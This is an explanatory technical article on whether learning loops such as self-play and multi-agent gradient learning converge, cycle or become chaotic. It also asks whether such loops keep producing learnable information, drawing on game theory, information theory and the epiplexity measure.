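# Whether learning dynamics converge and stop generating new information

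## Background: learning loops, equilibria and three meanings of new information

Most machine-learning systems train on data that existed before training began, such as photographs, web pages or records of human games. In a learning loop, the learners' own behaviour supplies the data. For example, a chess program might play against a copy of itself, train on those games and then play again with a changed strategy, so each round of training changes the data for the next. Learning dynamics are the path that the learners' strategies or parameters follow as an update rule repeatedly changes them.

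People often conflate two questions about these loops: whether the dynamics settle, so that further training changes nothing, and whether the loop keeps producing anything worth learning. A loop may still produce new information after it has settled, or stop producing any while it is still moving. Rock-paper-scissors provides examples of both.

Whether a learning loop stops producing new information has become a practical question now that language models generate their own training problems. In principle, a self-play system can keep learning without limit, as *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) notes, but existing methods for language models do not keep improving over long runs. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a central failure in which the loop synthesises more data without giving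 the next round more to learn.

### How learners come to produce their own data

In self-play, a learner's opponents or tasks come from current or past copies of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic version as a loop. A copy of the current agent is frozen, and the agent trains until it beats that copy by some margin, if training can find such an improvement. The improved agent then becomes the new opponent, and the loop repeats. No one chooses the sequence of opponents beforehand. In the language-model version, one copy, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, answers them.

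Loops also arise when several learners train together, each by gradient descent on its own loss. A loss is a number that training tries to make small, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it fastest. With a single loss, descent normally ends in a local minimum. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when each learner's loss also depends on the other learners' parameters. Each learner's step then changes the gradients of the others. The combined motion is in general not descent on any single function, so there is no general reason to expect it to stop. In their smallest example, one learner controls a number $x$ and has loss $xy$, while the other controls $y$ and has loss $-xy$. With infinitesimally small steps, the point $(x, y)$ circles the origin forever at a constant distance,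 even though the origin is the only point where neither learner could reduce its loss by moving alone.

*Inverse-Weighted Survival Games* (2021) defines training as adversarial when two learners have exactly opposite losses, and gives generative adversarial networks (GANs) as an example. In a GAN, a generator network produces artificial images, for example, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones, so the discriminator's training data change whenever the generator does. Some self-play is also adversarial, as in chess. A GAN is not self-play, though, because its two networks do different jobs and a copy of one cannot replace the other.

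### Games, best responses and exploitability

Game theory supplies the vocabulary for what such learners are aiming at. A payoff matrix lists what a player earns for every combination of moves. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the row player's payoffs are these:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

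The column player earns the negative of each entry, so the two players' payoffs always add up to zero and the game is called zero-sum. A pure strategy always plays the same move, such as rock. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move. If the row player uses the mixed strategy $x$ and the column player uses $y$, the row player's expected payoff is $x^{\top}Ay$, where $A$ is the payoff matrix.

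A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. For example, "always paper" is the best response to "always rock". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Every strategy earns zero on average against an opponent who plays this way. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) points out the drawback that the equilibrium strategy, though no strategy can beat it, cannot beat any other strategy either.

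Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium, by how much best-responding opponents could gain:

$$\text{exploitability}(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max_i\,(Ay)_i-\min_j\,(A^{\top}x)_j\Big].$$

Here $(Ay)_i$ is the row player's payoff from playing move $i$ against $y$, and $(A^{\top}x)_j$ is the row player's payoff when the column player plays move $j$ against $x$. The bracket, which *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) calls the duality gap, is the sum of what each player could gain by switching. Suppose both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper is then the best reply, earning 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and exploitability is 1/4. If both always play rock, exploitability is 1. It is 0 only at the equilibrium.

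Papers differ on whether to include the factor of one half. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages the two players' gains, as the formula above does, whereas *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) adds them. Both definitions give the same equilibria, but the published numbers are twice as large when the gains are added.

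Whether self-play makes a learner stronger overall also depends on whether the game is transitive. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so strategies can be ranked. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a non-transitive game. Balduzzi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which every agent has a rating and the payoff between two agents is the difference between their ratings. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and that in the cyclic part each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. The basic self-play loop relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest predecessor also beats the earlier ones, and this assumption fails in the cyclic part.

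### Ways for the dynamics to behave

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) simulated players learning in randomly generated games. The outcomes included single fixed points, multiple fixed points, limit cycles and chaos.

A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. It need not be a Nash equilibrium. Under the replicator rule, a standard model of both evolution and learning, the probability of each move grows in proportion to its current size times its payoff advantage over the average:

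$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}).$$

A move with probability zero therefore stays at zero. Two replicator learners that both play only rock will keep playing rock forever, even though either would gain by switching to paper.

A limit cycle is a closed loop that neighbouring paths approach. Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield found both limit cycles and chaos among rock-paper-scissors learners that gradually forget old rewards (*Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*). Recurrence is a looser kind of repetition, in which the dynamics repeatedly return arbitrarily close to earlier states. Boone and Piliouras (2019) show in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that a single population following the replicator rule in ordinary rock-paper-scissors moves round the equilibrium on a closed loop. The population's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium, a measure of how much two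 probability distributions differ, stays constant. These loops are not limit cycles, because each starting point has its own loop and no loop attracts the others.

Chaos means that tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so long-run prediction fails. The growth rate is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. Sato and colleagues simulated two separate learners. When ties gave both players a payoff of zero, the motion was regular. When a tie gave one player 0.25 and the other −0.25, some but not all starting points led to chaos. The largest exponent they list for that game is about 0.049, so a small error grows by a factor of 2.7 roughly every 20 units of time. Chaotic motion can also be recurrent. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes the chaos of Sato's learners as recurrent and contrasts it with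 a chaotic system that does not return.

The distinction between the last iterate and the average iterate matters for almost every claim about convergence. The last iterate is the strategy in use now, which is the one an opponent faces, and the average iterate is the average of all strategies used so far. Researchers have known for decades that a large family of learning rules drives the average to equilibrium in zero-sum games. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes a gradual shift of attention to the last iterate. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) proves that the last iterate of counterfactual regret minimisation, a family of algorithms well known from poker programs, can fail to settle in rock-paper-scissors even as the average converges to one third for each move.

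### What could count as new

"New information" can mean at least three things here, and a loop can supply one of them without the others.

The simplest meaning of new information is behaviour that has not occurred before. The amount of it depends on how precisely one measures behaviour. If probabilities are measured in whole percentage points, rock-paper-scissors has exactly 5,151 mixed strategies. Any learner of the game must eventually stop producing new strategies at that resolution, whether it converges, cycles or behaves chaotically. Go also has a finite number of strategies, but the number is so large that the limit does not matter in practice.

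Another meaning is unpredictability. The standard measure is Shannon's entropy, which Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, write as

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a choice among three equally likely moves carries $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. It matters what one is trying to predict. A learner's moves may be random while its strategy stands still. In the chaotic case the strategy itself becomes hard to forecast, although the rule that moves it contains no randomness at all.

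The remaining meaning is reusable structure, which consists of regularities that help a learner predict later data or handle other tasks. Entropy does not measure this, since pure noise has high entropy. In *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby treat processes with constant output and completely random output as equally trivial, because a short description covers either one. A process can still have both randomness and structure, which *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) treats as independent properties that often occur together. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues use the term epiplexity for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

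Whether something contains reusable structure depends on the observer. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student could learn a great deal, and an alien with vast aerospace knowledge might find nothing new in them. They define a system as open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any given moment, some later products will always be harder to predict than earlier ones. Learnability means that a longer record of past products makes the next ones easier to predict. A television showing random noise fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, only irreducible chance remains. Repeatedly switching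 the television to arbitrary new distributions provides novelty but not learnability, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose a learner playing rock-paper-scissors always switches to the best response to its own last strategy. If it starts with rock, it switches to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and it repeats this three-step cycle for as long as training runs.

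Every new version in this run beats its predecessor in every game, so its win rate against the previous version is perfect. But from the third version on, every version also loses every game to the one two steps back, and exploitability stays at 1 throughout. The learner produces no new strategies after the third step. An observer who arrives later and doesn't know the position in the cycle lacks 1.58 bits of information, and can get them by seeing a single move. Crutchfield and Feldman give the general rule that a sequence with period $p$ has $\log_2 p$ bits of structure linking its past to its future, and no uncertainty per symbol once the observer knows the position.

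The average iterate is much less exploitable. After $T$ steps, the counts of the three moves differ by at most one, and the exploitability of the average is either 0 or $1/T$. The average therefore converges to the equilibrium even though the learner keeps cycling. This convergence depends on the payoffs. Suppose rock's win over scissors pays 2 instead of 1. The best responses to pure moves don't change, so the learner follows the same cycle and the average still tends to one third for each move. But the equilibrium is now 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors, and a player who always chooses rock earns 1/3 per game against the average.

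Suppose a learner is at the equilibrium of the ordinary game. Every move earns zero on average, so the replicator rule never changes the strategy again. (A best-response rule would also leave it unchanged, but only if it didn't switch between tied strategies, since every strategy is a best response here.) By any definition this learner has converged. Yet each of its moves carries 1.58 bits, so a thousand games yield about 1,585 unpredictable bits. These bits are useless to a learner because the moves are independent draws. Past moves don't help an opponent predict the next one, and an opponent who already knows the three probabilities learns nothing from further games.

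The chaotic learners of Sato and colleagues have unpredictable strategies as well as unpredictable moves, but their average payoff is the same as at the equilibrium. So a loop may produce nothing new even if it fails to converge, and its output may still vary from one move to the next after it has converged. Because rock-paper-scissors has very little to learn, none of these learners finds much structure that another could reuse, whether or not its dynamics converge.

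## Whether computation alone can create information

According to an argument from information theory, no closed loop can add information, whatever the learning rule and even if there is far more to learn in the game than in rock-paper-scissors. If so, it hardly matters whether the dynamics converge, because a loop that never converged would also produce no new information.

### The argument that a closed loop adds nothing

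One version of the argument uses mutual information. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. Suppose $W$ is something one wants to know, $X$ is data about it, and $Y$ is the result of any computation on $X$, possibly with the help of random numbers unrelated to $W$. The data processing inequality is

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W).$$

For example, software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but the sharpened picture cannot narrow down the number any further than the blurred one already did. (A person may find the sharpened picture easier to read, but the inequality has no term for ease of reading.)

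Another version concerns individual objects instead of probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. For any computable function $f$,

$$K(f(x))\le K(x)+K(f)+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. The reason is simple: one can always produce $f(x)$ by running the shortest program for $x$ and then the program for $f$.

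Under this bound, a learning loop can add very little information, because anyone who has the update rule and the starting state can compute the state after $t$ steps given only $t$. Writing down $t$ takes about $\log_2 t$ bits, so a million steps of training add roughly 20 bits, whether the loop converges, cycles or behaves chaotically. Random choices during training add little more, because software usually computes them from a short seed with a pseudorandom generator.

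Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to argue that this notion of information misses something. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by self-play, without any human games. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, yet the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters and plays at a superhuman level. By the Kolmogorov bound, the network contains hardly more information than the rules, the algorithm and the seed. Even perfect play has low complexity, because a short program called minimax would find it, given enough time, by following every possible line of play to the end.

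### Information for an observer with limited computing power

Both inequalities are correct, but they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Kolmogorov complexity counts the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. The running time of minimax grows exponentially with the size of the board, so using it to choose even the first move in chess is impractical. For a player with a realistic computing budget, having the rules is very different from having AlphaZero's network. Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to the observer's computing budget.

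Pseudorandom generators are the clearest case of computation creating information in this sense. A cryptographic generator stretches a seed of $k$ random bits into $n$ bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses, except with a negligible advantage $\varepsilon(k)$. (A polynomial-time test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed, so for that observer the output has only $k$ bits of uncertainty. For a polynomial-time observer, it provably has more than $n-2-n\varepsilon(k)$ bits. A 256-bit seed can yield a million bits that are nearly all unpredictable in practice. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

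Those million bits are only noise, though, and AlphaZero's network is not. To separate noise from structure, Finzi and colleagues use a two-part code. To send a data set $X$ to someone, one first sends a program $P$ that assigns a probability to every possible data set, and then sends $X$ in a code based on those probabilities, which costs $\log_2 1/P(X)$ bits. A more elaborate program takes longer to send but may shorten the rest of the message. Of all the programs that run within a time limit $T$, let $P^\star$ be the one with the smallest expected total:

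$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\},$$

$$S_T(X)=|P^\star|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)].$$

The length of the program, $S_T$, is the epiplexity. The number of bits needed to encode the data given the program, $H_T$, is the time-bounded entropy. Coin tosses have as much time-bounded entropy as possible and almost no epiplexity, because no program compresses them better than a very short one that treats all sequences as equally likely. The same is true of the moves of a rock-paper-scissors player at equilibrium. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either.

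Both quantities depend on the time limit. A longer limit admits more programs, so the total $S_T+H_T$ can only fall or stay the same. Epiplexity usually rises with the time limit while time-bounded entropy falls, because a larger model with more training finds patterns in what previously looked like noise. With an enormous time limit, this trend can reverse. For example, a chess program with no time limit can be short because it needs only the rules and minimax, while one with limited time must be much longer because it needs knowledge of openings, piece values and tactics to make up for the search it doesn't have time for. On this account, AlphaZero's training computed that knowledge from the rules. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the supporting experiments use simpler systems.

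### Estimating structure from a loss curve

No one can search through every program that runs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Their simplest estimate needs only the loss curve of a training run. Before each training step, the current model $P_i$ predicts the next piece of data $Z_i$, and encoding that piece with the model's probabilities costs $\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i)$ bits. The model then trains on the piece. A receiver who starts with the same untrained network can decode each piece and take the same training step, and so ends up with both the data and the final network $P_M$. The total cost therefore covers both. Subtracting what the data would cost under the final network leaves an estimate of the information in the network itself:

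$$\hat S=\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right).$$

On a graph of loss against the amount of data, this is the area under the curve and above the final loss. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays at 2. The region is a triangle with an area of one million bits, or 125 kilobytes. On coin tosses the loss never falls, so the area is zero. On an alternating sequence the loss drops to almost nothing within a few tokens, so the area is tiny. The time-bounded entropy is the final loss on fresh data multiplied by the size of the data set.

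The area estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one code length from another, but each is only an upper bound on the shortest possible length, so the difference need not be an upper or lower bound on the quantity being estimated. The argument also shows that a program of roughly the estimated length exists, but not that it runs within the time limit.

Finzi and colleagues therefore also use a stricter method, requential coding, in which a student network trains on samples from a teacher network. Encoding each sample takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. These bits add up to the length of an explicit program with a known running time. Requential coding typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the area estimate. The area estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank data sets similarly in most of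 their comparisons. Both methods cover only neural networks of a chosen type, so a shorter program of some other kind may exist.

### Order, noise and structure from three simple rules

The clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with the value 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are $2^8=256$ rules, and one byte can specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues ran each rule on a random row of 64 cells for 1,000 steps, took the resulting row as the input, and ran the rule for 48 more steps to get the output. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the output from the input. The estimates use the stricter method and are for 100 million tokens of output.

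The input determines the output exactly, so the Shannon entropy of the output given the input is zero for every rule. The results for the transformers were very different:

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then stays flat | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Falls slowly, with continued progress | Medium | High |

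Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps move the pattern 48 cells to the right. A reversible transformation cannot add much to the total $S_T+H_T$ if a short, fast program can undo it, and here that program only has to move the pattern back.

The formulas for rules 30 and 54 differ only in that the cell and its left neighbour swap places. If $l$, $c$ and $r$ are the old values of the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, the new value is $l\oplus(c\vee r)$ under rule 30 and $c\oplus(l\vee r)$ under rule 54, where $\vee$ gives 1 if either value is 1 and $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one is. Yet 48 steps of rule 30 looked like pure noise to the transformers, whereas rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways.

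These results also depend on the compute budget. With only eight steps of rule 30, a transformer learned to predict the output as well as is theoretically possible. For rule 54, more compute eventually reduced the epiplexity. In a separate experiment with 64 steps, Finzi and colleagues compared transformers that predicted the final row directly with transformers that wrote out every fourth row along the way. At small budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter code, and its epiplexity rose with the budget, presumably because the network learned more kinds of glider and collision. Past a threshold, the step-by-step transformers gave the shorter code and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. They had probably learned the short rule and ran it, and a network with enough compute to do that doesn't need to know about gliders.

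A model may also need skills that the process generating its data lacks. Another experiment ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid the first few input cells from the transformers. Their epiplexity grew with the number of hidden cells, although the program generating the data hardly changed. To predict well, the transformers had to infer which hidden values were consistent with the output they had already seen, which the automaton never does.

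A loop that settles or repeats a short cycle resembles rule 15, because a learner can soon predict its output and then learns nothing more from it. A loop whose behaviour looks random resembles rule 30, and one that keeps producing strategies with learnable patterns would resemble rule 54. Liu and colleagues, who apply epiplexity to self-play in language models, similarly look for a "Goldilocks Zone" between data that are too simple and data that look random to the current model.

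This is only an analogy. An automaton does not learn, and the transformer trained on it does not affect it, whereas a learner in self-play affects the data it learns from. The analogy also applies only to the loop's output, not to its dynamics. The rock-paper-scissors learner at equilibrium has converged, yet its moves are as unpredictable as the output of rule 30.

Chaotic dynamics can produce learnable structure, not only noise. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the state of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, 30 Lyapunov times ahead. (A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time.) The model failed at forecasting, since knowing the starting state barely changed its loss, but it still learned the butterfly-shaped distribution of states that the system visits in the long run.

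### Generative Containment

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the data processing inequality directly to language models that train on their own output. They call the result Generative Containment. Let $X$ be the capability that the model is trying to acquire, treated as a random variable, and let $P_t$ be the model's parameters in round $t$. The model generates training data $Q_t$, and training on them produces $P_{t+1}$. The key assumption is that neither step uses any signal about $X$ apart from $P_t$, and that any random sampling is unrelated to $X$. The variables then form a chain,

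$$X\to P_t\to(P_t,Q_t)\to P_{t+1},$$

in which each one depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. By the data processing inequality, $P_{t+1}$ can contain no more information about $X$ than $P_t$ and $Q_t$ contain together. Since $Q_t$ contains nothing about $X$ that is not already in $P_t$, it follows that

$$I(X;P_{t+1})\le I(X;P_t).$$

Information about the target can therefore only shrink or stay the same from one round to the next, whatever the method of generating data or training on them. Outside data, or checks against correct answers, can add information because they break the assumption.

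The result is valid, but it doesn't conflict with epiplexity, because mutual information doesn't account for computation. A theory's axioms determine its theorems, so by this measure a model that contains only the axioms already has all the information about which theorems follow.

If $X$ is perfect play in chess, the rules determine it, so $X has only one possible value and there is no uncertainty to reduce. The mutual information is therefore zero in every round, and the inequality reduces to $0\le 0$ however much the program improves. Now let $X$ be perfect play in a randomly chosen game. If the rules of that game count as part of $P_t$, then $P_t$ contains all the information about $X$ from the start. If they don't, the wins and losses used in training are a signal about $X$ from outside $P_t$, and the assumption fails. The inequality doesn't limit how well the program can learn to play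 in any of these cases.

Wang and colleagues also show that a model can improve without correct answers from outside. In one of their loops, they trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on questions it had generated, treating its most common answer to each question as correct. Its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 53.6%. If the assumption holds in this case, the weights already contained the relevant information and training made it usable.

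Containment also does not explain why such loops get worse, because the inequality allows the information to stay constant forever. The 15-round run used to illustrate the decline also included checks against the correct answers, so it does not meet the assumption.

A learning loop does need outside information when the target includes facts that no computation could derive from what the loop already has. A language model whose training data contain no trace of a laboratory experiment's result cannot reliably find that result by setting itself questions, however long it trains. This is compatible with the view of Liu and colleagues that processing a fixed source creates no new Shannon information but can change how much a learner with a limited budget can learn from it.

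Researchers also use "epiplexity" in both senses, which makes the two claims easy to confuse. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines an agent's epiplexity as the mutual information between its state and the hidden structure of its environment. The data processing inequality means that a closed loop cannot raise epiplexity in that sense, but it sets no such limit on epiplexity defined as the length of the best program.

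### Evidence for the measure, and its limits

Epiplexity is a new measure, and there is little evidence that it is useful. Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. But this lower bound grows very slowly, and the proof does not identify any such data.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as "largely untested". To test it, they trained small language models separately on five kinds of text, including code, research papers and Wikipedia, and measured each model's average accuracy on seven other tasks. Epiplexity and accuracy correlated at 0.88 (p = 0.05). This is encouraging, but it comes from five data points,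 and two of the researchers, Shikai Qiu and Andrew Gordon Wilson, helped devise epiplexity.

When they used epiplexity to choose training data, the benefit was small. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% accuracy, against 42.8% with the best existing method and 42.2% with no selection. In another experiment, closer to a closed loop, they rewarded a text generator for raising the epiplexity of a learner's training data, without any outside check on whether the text was correct. The learner did better on a standard set of language tasks than one trained on text from an unrewarded copy of the generator.

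Even real structure may be useless for a given task, since epiplexity measures the amount of structure and not what it is about. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on the same chess games in two formats, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity, presumably because the model had to work out how the game could have reached that position. After some further training, the position-first models were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

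Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, find a similar gap for an approximation of epiplexity that can serve as a training objective for image models. They construct two representations of the same inputs that get identical scores, although a simple classifier is always right using one and can only guess using the other. They also trained image models with different objectives. One model's representation was highly predictable, with an observer able to remove 84% of the prediction error on new images, against 19% for another model. But the predictable representation allowed only 3.3% accuracy at naming what was in a photograph, compared with 7.0% for the other. Both accuracies are very low, after only ten passes through the training images. The results concern the approximation, not epiplexity itself.

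A model can keep learning from its own output only if that output contains structure it has not yet extracted. The usual estimates of epiplexity instead start from an untrained network, so they measure how much such a network could learn from the data. A chess program that has stopped improving may therefore still produce games with high epiplexity, even though it has nothing left to learn from them. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity that takes an existing model as given, but they leave its use for choosing further training data to later work.

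## When simple learning rules settle, cycle or become chaotic

How much can be learned from a loop's output depends partly on how the learners' strategies change. Mathematicians have worked out these changes in detail for simple learning rules, mostly in games small enough to write down as a payoff matrix. Whether the players' strategies settle depends on the game, the learning rule, and seemingly minor details, such as whether the players update simultaneously or take turns.

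### Games in which learning settles

Learning settles most reliably in potential games. These games have a function $P$ of everyone's strategies, called a potential, and whenever one player changes strategy alone, $P$ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Suppose two friends each go to either a café or a park, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Their shared payoff is a potential. If they take turns and each switches only when doing so raises their payoff, every switch raises $P$. There are only finitely many combinations of choices, so $P$ must eventually stop rising, and the friends are then at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching alone.

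Simple learning rules may settle on a poor outcome. If two friends each get a payoff of 2 from meeting at the café and 1 from meeting at the park, and they start at the park, they stay there because going to the café alone has a payoff of 0. They never meet at the café, so their own play never gives them a reason to leave the park.

The argument also holds only if the players take turns. If the friends start in different places and both move at once to where the other was, they swap places forever. Small steps often avoid this overshooting, but some rules can be chaotic even in games with a potential. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, one of the corrected algorithms that converge in zero-sum games. It finds that in two-player potential games, tiny differences in the players' cumulative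 payoffs grow exponentially under this algorithm.

### Fictitious play and Shapley's game

In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules for games, each player counts the opponent's past moves and plays a best response to those frequencies. The learner in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example responded only to the opponent's latest strategy. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) traces the study of learning dynamics in games back to the proof that the average of fictitious play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games.

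The reason is easiest to see in continuous time. Let $x$ and $y$ be the averages of the two players' past moves, $b$ the row player's best response to $y$, and $c$ the column player's best response to $x$. Each average moves towards the current best response:

$$\dot{x}=b-x,\qquad \dot{y}=c-y.$$

The duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by best-responding to the averages, is $V=b^{\top}Ay-x^{\top}Ac$. As long as $b$ and $c$ stay the same,

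$$\dot V=b^{\top}A(c-y)-(b-x)^{\top}Ac=-b^{\top}Ay+x^{\top}Ac=-V.$$

The term $b^{\top}Ac$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, because whatever one player wins the other loses. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t}$. The continuous form of fictitious play divides both velocities by $t$, because each new move changes the average less as the history grows, so the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The average converges even if the moves never settle, as long as each unbroken run of one move becomes a negligible share of the history.

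In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which this fails. In a simple version, two players play rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0. The only equilibrium is still one third for each move, but the payoffs do not add up to a constant, so the cancellation above no longer holds. Suppose the row player has been winning with rock against scissors. The column player eventually switches to paper, the row player then switches to scissors, the column player to rock, and so on through all six outcomes in which somebody wins. In the long run, each outcome lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. By the time a player switches, the latest outcome makes up about 32% of all play so far, so the averages keep swinging and never converge.

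Players who fail to converge have not necessarily failed to learn, and they can earn more than they would at the equilibrium. The players on this cycle never tie, so together they earn 1 in every round, compared with an average of 2/3 at the equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a three-player game in which learners on a six-step cycle can earn arbitrarily more than they would at the equilibrium.

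Biggar and Papadimitriou also identify which cycles are stable, meaning that players who start anywhere in some region of strategies end up following the cycle. A cycle is stable under the continuous form of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator rule, and a computer can test any given cycle in polynomial time. In a diagram where an arrow runs from one outcome to another whenever a single player would gain by making that change, a cycle is stable if no arrow leads out of it. One can often check this by eye. Shapley's cycle of six outcomes meets this condition if a tie is slightly worse than a loss. Cycles of four outcomes, such as the one in matching pennies, are a special case because the moves keep cycling but the averages still converge to equilibrium.

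### Circles and spirals

Gradient learning can cycle too, and here the result depends on the size and order of the steps. The smallest example is again the game in which the learners controlling $x$ and $y$ have losses $xy$ and $-xy$. In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent with step size $\eta$, both learners use the old values:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding gives

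$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2),$$

since the cross terms cancel. The squared distance from the equilibrium thus grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance itself grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps and about 145-fold in 1,000. In continuous time the distance never changes, because the motion is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium. A finite step follows a straight tangent to the circle and so ends slightly outside it.

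A smaller step size slows this drift without stopping it. With $\eta=0.01$, covering the same stretch of time takes 1,000 steps, and the distance grows by about 5%. Taking turns prevents the outward spiral for step sizes below 2. If the second learner uses the first learner's new value, so that $y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_{t+1}$, then $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays exactly constant, which confines the learners to an ellipse. They still don't converge, but at $\eta=0.1$ their distance from the equilibrium never varies by more than about 5%. The same rotation causes problems in training generative adversarial networks.

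Results in continuous time can be a poor guide to what happens on a computer, where learning rules run in finite steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three step-by-step rules, two from models of evolution and imitation and one from machine learning. All three approach the replicator rule as the steps shrink to zero. With finite steps they can behave very differently, from converging to becoming chaotic, even in symmetric games with two moves per player.

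### Why regularised learners keep returning

The circling of $x$ and $y$ is an instance of a much more general result. In follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of rules common in machine learning, player $i$ adds up the payoff that each move would have earned so far in a vector of scores $s_i$, and then plays

$$x_i=\arg\max_{x}\,\{\langle s_i,x\rangle-h_i(x)\}.$$

The first term favours moves with high scores. The second, the regulariser, is a penalty that usually keeps the player from putting all the probability on one move. When $h_i$ is the negative entropy, each move's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, and the rule is multiplicative weights. Its continuous-time version is the replicator rule.

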